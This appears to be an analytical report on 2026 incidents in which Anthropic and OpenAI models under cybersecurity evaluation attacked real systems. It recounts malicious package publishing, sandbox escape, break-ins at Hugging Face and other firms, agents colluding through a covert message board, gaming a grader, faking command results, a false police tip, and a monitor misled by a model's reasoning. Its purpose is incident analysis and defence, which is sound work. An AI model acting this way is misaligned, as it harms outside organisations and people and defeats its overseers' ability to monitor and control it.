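| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise's documents named a software package that did not exist on PyPI | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems installed, then used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
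| An internal research model | The practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised the company as real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget (the amount of text it could process) |

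The Mythos 5 incident has some outside corroboration. In the newsletter *Edition 14*, Hakan (2026), a journalist who covered the case, credits a researcher called Boyd with identifying the package on PyPI as "mlflow-ui". Anthropic's report had not named it.

### How Anthropic found the incidents, and what it missed

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing past evaluation runs, not through an alert. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had found three incidents. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest incident dated from April.

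Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) explains why the company had not noticed either. In the spring, Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default but overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside companies' environments. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

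The July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, partly for speed, and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The missed runs included the Opus 4.6 incident from January, the earliest of the four incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged (just under 2 percent). The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

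Finding all four again is reassuring but doesn't prove that the scan misses few incidents. A scan that catches only half of them would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4). Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like. The scan could still miss a connection made by a script that never printed an address.

The July incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, but that fraction is not a reliable rate of misconduct because Anthropic has not said how many of the runs had an open path. Fewer still would have had both an open path and a target the model couldn't reach.

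### Why the verdict changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (In an alignment failure, the model's own conduct departs from what its developers want.) It reasoned that the models had been given false information and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It also noted that the most recent of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real target.

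By August 31, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems as well as the operational one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, calls them biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and recklessness, which is continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also concluded that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

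Mythos 5's run shows why that was a mistake. Early on, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. From then on, it mostly described what it encountered as part of the simulation, including the real security scanners that installed its package.

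Anthropic showed each tool result from the run individually to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, or after about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic treats this gap as evidence of bias, but some of the gap may be reasonable because the copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. A human tester told the same thing would also have discounted some signs of access.

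The model's answers also depended on when and how researchers asked. When they interrupted the run near the point where the model chose its plan, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did. Describing a question as a private note that no operator would read raised the rate of such admissions from 13 to 27 percent.

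### What the resampling experiments found

Anthropic also replayed the incidents from points partway through, usually after editing the evidence the model saw. These resampling experiments are a better test than asking the model questions because the results don't depend on what the model says about itself.

Researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added signs that PyPI was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time. This result is the strongest evidence against the July verdict, because if a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the model go ahead less often.

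A more explicit edit did work. When a tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of continuations it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

Reminders about the limits of the exercise quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The incident runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a limit stated once in the opening prompt might not have been enough.

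The internal research model looked much better in July because it had stopped by itself. When researchers restarted it from that moment and let it take up to 10 actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further 10 actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50 percent chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

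Researchers changed the same model's instructions to offer a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command within four turns in every continuation from the point where it found its target dead. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software made the command fail. This second configuration error kept the model working on a task it had already recognised as impossible.

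Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and so it had permission to access the site. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made no difference, since the model already treated it as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of continuations in which the model contacted the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining contact only read data. An operator's note forbidding access reduced the share to zero.

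Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts by examining the models' internal activity. In 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool produced descriptions suggesting that the model registered the environment as real. The tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive by themselves.

### Would other models have done the same?

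To test more models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor played the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In 82 percent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

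The ranking is more informative than the rates. The auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so a fixed exercise would probably produce less of it. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Attacking a simulation harms no one, but a model's willingness to attack what it believes is fake is still a concern, because Mythos 5 and the internal research model mistook real systems for fake ones.

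Newer models did better at some points but not at others. When Opus 5 was placed at the moment when Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it declined to go ahead on its next turn every time, while Mythos 5 itself declined about 23 percent of the time. But Opus 5 almost never declined when it was placed at the point where the internal research model had turned to its target's neighbours.

Part of the difference between models may come from training. Anthropic designed some training tasks to be impossible and rewarded the model for accepting that they were. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees had found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a copy trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged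 about 2.8.

Faulty training tasks may also have taught the model to misbehave. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest with the excuse that the environment was simulated. This often happened in tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The rate fell during training, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded this behaviour, and it has not found a single root cause.

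### The monitor that believed the model

Anthropic ran the incident transcripts through an existing monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check transcripts after the event for sabotage or unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

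Removing the reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. The monitor caught the internal research model only because the model had written about the harm it was doing, and nothing in the tool calls or results triggered a flag. An investigator should therefore have a transcript reviewed both with and without the model's reasoning, and closely examine any disagreement between the two reviews.

The scan of 481 million transcripts may have the same weakness, because its second stage also relied on Claude's reading. That stage caught the Mythos 5 incident despite the same reasoning, but it could have missed other cases in which a model explained its actions persuasively.

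### The case for each label

The case for calling these incidents configuration errors is stronger than the September assessment might suggest. The models didn't break out of anything. They were told to attack a target, and the prompt described the network incorrectly. Such exercises are often designed to look real, so a target's realism doesn't prove that it is a real system. Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to conceal what it had done. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, written after the September assessment, still took this view, saying that the environment had accidentally lied to the model, "and the model believed it".

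That description fits Mythos 5 poorly, since making the model doubt that it was in a simulation did not stop it. It doesn't fit Opus 4.7 at all, because Opus 4.7 knew it was handling real people's data and admitted every time researchers asked that nobody had authorised this.

In a separate case, Mythos 5 misbehaved without any configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project.

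In the four incidents, the open path and the models' conduct were both necessary for the harm, in that removing either would probably have prevented it.

If the path to outside systems had been closed, the same models would probably have attacked only practice machines. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and its review of recent evaluations in its own sandboxes found no case where a model broke out to reach outside systems. A capable enough model might still have forced a way through. Mythos 5 tried to cross a simulated sandbox boundary in about 59 percent of runs when its task required it.

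If the models had behaved better, they would still have reached real systems through the open path, but they would then have left them alone. The resampling experiments support this. The path stayed open in the edited transcripts, yet the attacks stopped when the model read a clear prohibition or, in the internal model's case, when researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

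The wording of the prompts, for which the operators were responsible, was a third contributor. A prompt that listed the permitted targets might have prevented some of the incidents even with the path open. The US government's label of "control incident" requires uninstructed action. It is harder to apply here because the prompts instructed the models to attack something without saying where the attack should end.

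A developer writing up such a case should record each cause separately: a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, the prompts set no boundary, and the models attacked real systems despite evidence that the systems were real.

Nearly all the evidence about the models' conduct comes from Anthropic, which built them. METR's agreement gave it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. Its autumn publications about Anthropic address other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on that internal report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript,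 so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

### A false police tip, with no open path to explain

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its assignment was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, so it was supposed to be on the internet. One of the pages had a form for tips, where the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of a suspect.

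ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the message as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the message on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Only the content of the form was wrong, and investigators could find that only in the transcript or the recipient's records. Tests for an open path would not have helped. A flow log would have shown an ordinary connection to an ordinary website, and a probe from an empty sandbox would have confirmed that web access worked as planned.

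That leaves the instructions and the model's conduct as possible causes. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. An investigator could fairly call this a gap in the instructions. The gap may explain why the model used a form, if it considered the rules at all, but it doesn't explain why the model posed as a witness. Nobody had asked it to do that, and few people would need a rule against it.

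Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes the tip and several other kinds of behaviour, including using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company considers all of these significantly less severe than the four incidents. Its claim that the September scan found nothing else as serious is therefore consistent with these behaviours, but leaves all of them out.

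### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's fixes address both causes. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Before restarting its internal evaluations, it moved the high-risk ones to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Training uses a different version, to avoid rewarding models for learning to evade the classifier.

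Outside companies that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can reach only the model's own interface, and the company verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally from inside a second sandbox.
- Someone confirms that the exercise can be solved.
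- Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions.
- A monitor that knows those limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works.

The prompts must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

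To improve the models' conduct, Anthropic is removing training tasks that reward cheating and adding more that reward a model for stopping when it should. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, a situation it had never tested before these incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further after the tip, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders while the models' conduct remains unreliable, but Anthropic can't learn how a model behaves on the real web without giving it access.

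## Why did OpenAI take weeks to recognise what its agents were doing?

OpenAI took weeks because several teams each saw part of what its agents were doing, and nobody combined what they had seen. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May 2026. The company did not learn until July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face had been investigating the same break-in as an attack by an unknown outsider.

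### What OpenAI's staff saw

The earliest signals came from training. On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file that its sandbox couldn't reach. OpenAI reports that the agent left a note on the package mirror asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes while exploring the mirror and left their own, so the mirror became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the mirror, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

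By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the mirror to make it fetch material from the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules disallowed. OpenAI doesn't say which team saw this, whom it told or what it did next.

The later signals came from evaluation. ExploitGym is a capture-the-flag evaluation with 898 tasks, each of which requires the model to attack a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. That model's training began on June 11, when the message board was already in use, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI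 gave at the Black Hat security conference.

| Date | What staff noticed | How they read it | What was also true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and disallowed internet access | Not disclosed | Agents were using the board to help one another get online |
| June 27 | A port sweep inside the research network | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were behind it, and the run need not stop | Agents had taken administrator rights over the mirror the day before |
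| July 5 | An outage of the mirror, then signs of tampering | Someone or something had compromised the mirror at administrator level | Another unknown flaw in the mirror still offered a way out |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI's own data might be at risk | OpenAI's agents were the attackers |
| July 19 | Unusual requests by accounts connected with the mirror | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were behind them | The same evaluation had led to the Hugging Face break-in |

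The June 27 diagnosis was mostly right. Responders worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff then let the run continue, but a port sweep is easy to excuse in a hacking exercise. The mirror was not one of the exercise's targets, though, so tracing the activity to the evaluation didn't make it acceptable.

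On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account, settings that had been changed, and added software that could run commands. They opened an incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt mirror online at 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the mirror software.

Another hint came about 12 hours after the rebuild, before evaluations resumed, when three requests to outside addresses through the new mirror failed. OpenAI lists them in its table of events but doesn't say whether anyone noticed them at the time. Evaluations restarted on July 7, and a request got through at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

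On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox, so the agent connected out through the mirror instead. OpenAI does not mention any alert from that block. Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and on July 13 they regained administrator rights over the mirror. The next alert OpenAI describes came six days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19.

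Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 that day. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents took over a machine running the mirror and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert.

### The same break-in from Hugging Face's side

The intruder got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that made the company's servers run the intruder's code when they processed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the discovery to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. OpenAI later counted 41 servers on which its agents had run code. The agents went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend.

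Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, apparently using software built for security research.

Hugging Face could not identify the model or its owner. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention the correct explanation, that the model belonged to a developer who was testing it. The omission is understandable, since OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization.

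The security company Elastic lists the signs by which Hugging Face's responders recognised an agent. The intruder:

- repeated actions that had already succeeded, as parallel workers or an agent that had lost its context might
- followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands
- took inefficient routes that no human would choose
- left encryption keys and other evidence behind
- used search terms connected with AI benchmarks

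Repetition and careless mistakes suggest that a machine was responsible but don't identify its owner. The benchmark terms are more useful because they reveal the objective, and an ordinary thief has little use for the answers to an AI test. Hugging Face would still have had a long list of suspects, because many developers and researchers run such tests.

Coordination among many agents doesn't identify the owner either. In *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats*, an episode of Talos Takes, a podcast from Cisco's threat research group, the host describes how OpenAI models in June used public internet services to get around their sandboxes. She adds that some recent intrusions involving an attack framework called ARTEX have similar characteristics.

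### When hosted models refuse forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

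Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, finds it ironic that a Chinese model helped defend an American company against an American one.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had the same problem while working inside OpenAI. Cybersecurity filters interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

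The victim of a break-in can't count on a provider to do that during an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could perhaps approve incident responders in advance, but they would have to make sure that attackers couldn't pose as responders.

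### How the two investigations met

On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The disclosure described a large group of short-lived sandboxes and software for security research, both of which, in hindsight, fitted OpenAI's evaluation. But it gave no address, hostname or account name that another company could search for in its logs. OpenAI could still have searched its mirror's logs for requests to Hugging Face, which might have revealed the link three days earlier.

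The link emerged by accident on July 20. While following up the July 19 alert, OpenAI found an account on an outside file-storage service where its agents had kept stolen material, including Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and that its investigators had also found the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's mirror. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

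| Clue | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching credentials | OpenAI's agents held credentials that Hugging Face's attacker had also obtained | Two parties could have found the same credentials if these were already public |
| The shared storage account | Both investigations led to the same place | The account's login details had leaked publicly, so strangers could have used it too |
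| The mirror's hostname | The attack had some connection with OpenAI's internal systems | An intruder inside OpenAI could have left the same trace |

How much the credential match proves depends on where the two matching credentials came from. The agents had found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset, and they later stole others from inside Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say which group the two belonged to. If they were stolen from inside, both companies were almost certainly looking at the same theft, but if they came from the public dataset, the match alone could have been a coincidence.

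The three clues together are very hard to explain by coincidence, but none of them shows that an agent was the attacker. That evidence comes from OpenAI's transcripts. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set of about 1,300 transcripts wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages between July 7 and 13. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack used the unreleased research model, and about 5 percent used GPT-5.6 Sol.

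Hugging Face added evidence on July 27, in a timeline that *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes at length. The agents had taken over another company's code sandbox, hosted by the cloud provider Modal, and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It matched them with its platform records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

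The timeline can begin on July 9, two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, because it draws on the recovered logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 3,779 actions on July 9, when the agents were setting up their base, and a peak of 7,677 on July 11. Most of the actions achieved nothing, and the successful ones were hard to find among the failures.

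Neither company could see the attack's whole route alone. An investigator at Hugging Face could trace it back as far as the outside sandbox and the storage account, and one at OpenAI could trace it forward to the same places.

### Why nobody combined the signals earlier

OpenAI's internal team saw agents using the message board in May, and the responders saw the same thing on June 27. That information did not reach the leaders in charge of the company's response on July 5, who did not know about the board or understand its significance.

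Clearer rules might have helped OpenAI recognise sooner what its agents were doing. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on. It also says that agent behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer could reasonably treat the July compromise as a software flaw to repair, while a researcher might see an agent cheating on a test. Neither would necessarily think it was their job to stop the evaluation.

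The shared credential probably made the pattern harder to see, because it was hard to tell from the mirror's records whether one experiment or many had a problem. OpenAI doesn't say how much this contributed to the delay. The shared credential can't have been decisive, because the June 27 responders still identified the right evaluation.

OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during these evaluations, although it used AI monitors to read models' reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

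That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident and knew by then what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run after the June 27 alert.

This account of the delay comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist its own lawyers. The METR and Redwood review did not cover OpenAI's response. Outside scrutiny may still come. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

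### Why the agents behaved this way

OpenAI's evidence links the agents' use of a message board to tasks they could not solve. The 22 percent of ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 93 percent of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

Whether a model has solved a task doesn't reliably show whether the task was possible in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. If the same proportion holds for the tasks, at least 269 were impossible in the intended way, 71 more than the 198 that no model had solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some of the flags by other means.

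Within hours of starting the July message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. This would have been enough for a perfect score, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

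The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on their search for answers. Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of challenge solutions, which is consistent with both explanations. Wijk and colleagues relied on the agents' written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence, but many agents were unusually explicit about their plans.

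The agents also influenced one another. In the July period, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

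The "GO" message worked much like a prompt injection, except that it came from another of the developer's agents. One agent may have found the credential, another may have written the code and a third may have given the order, so investigators need the messages between agents as well as the transcript of the agent that opened the connection.

Training may have encouraged this cooperation. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official communication tool, and it believes agents carried the habit into settings where the tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

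In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The evaluation's bare setup therefore probably contributed significantly to the incident, although the test doesn't show which part of the ChatGPT setup reduced the risk.

The outside review supports much of this account but has limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

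They also found faked command results in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and all of the fakes appeared to be small tests. The finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors read.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires AI monitors to check written reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

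Under this rule, responders would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas the June 27 run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. They could still repeat the June mistake if the definition of a false alert lets them dismiss an alert by showing that the activity came from a cybersecurity exercise.

OpenAI plans new escalation triggers, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, whatever the agents' task. These should make a similar delay less likely. Under such a rule, the message board alone would have been enough to escalate the matter in May. The company also intends to specify which teams must join a response, and who may stop a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

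Several technical changes should limit the damage when people are slow to recognise a problem. OpenAI removed the package mirror from the affected research environment. It is putting high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw is less likely to open a path to the internet. It is also adding sensors to the host machines, along with decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

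When OpenAI published the plan on August 26, it was still building the plan's tools for stopping every evaluation of a given type at once and for ending a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.
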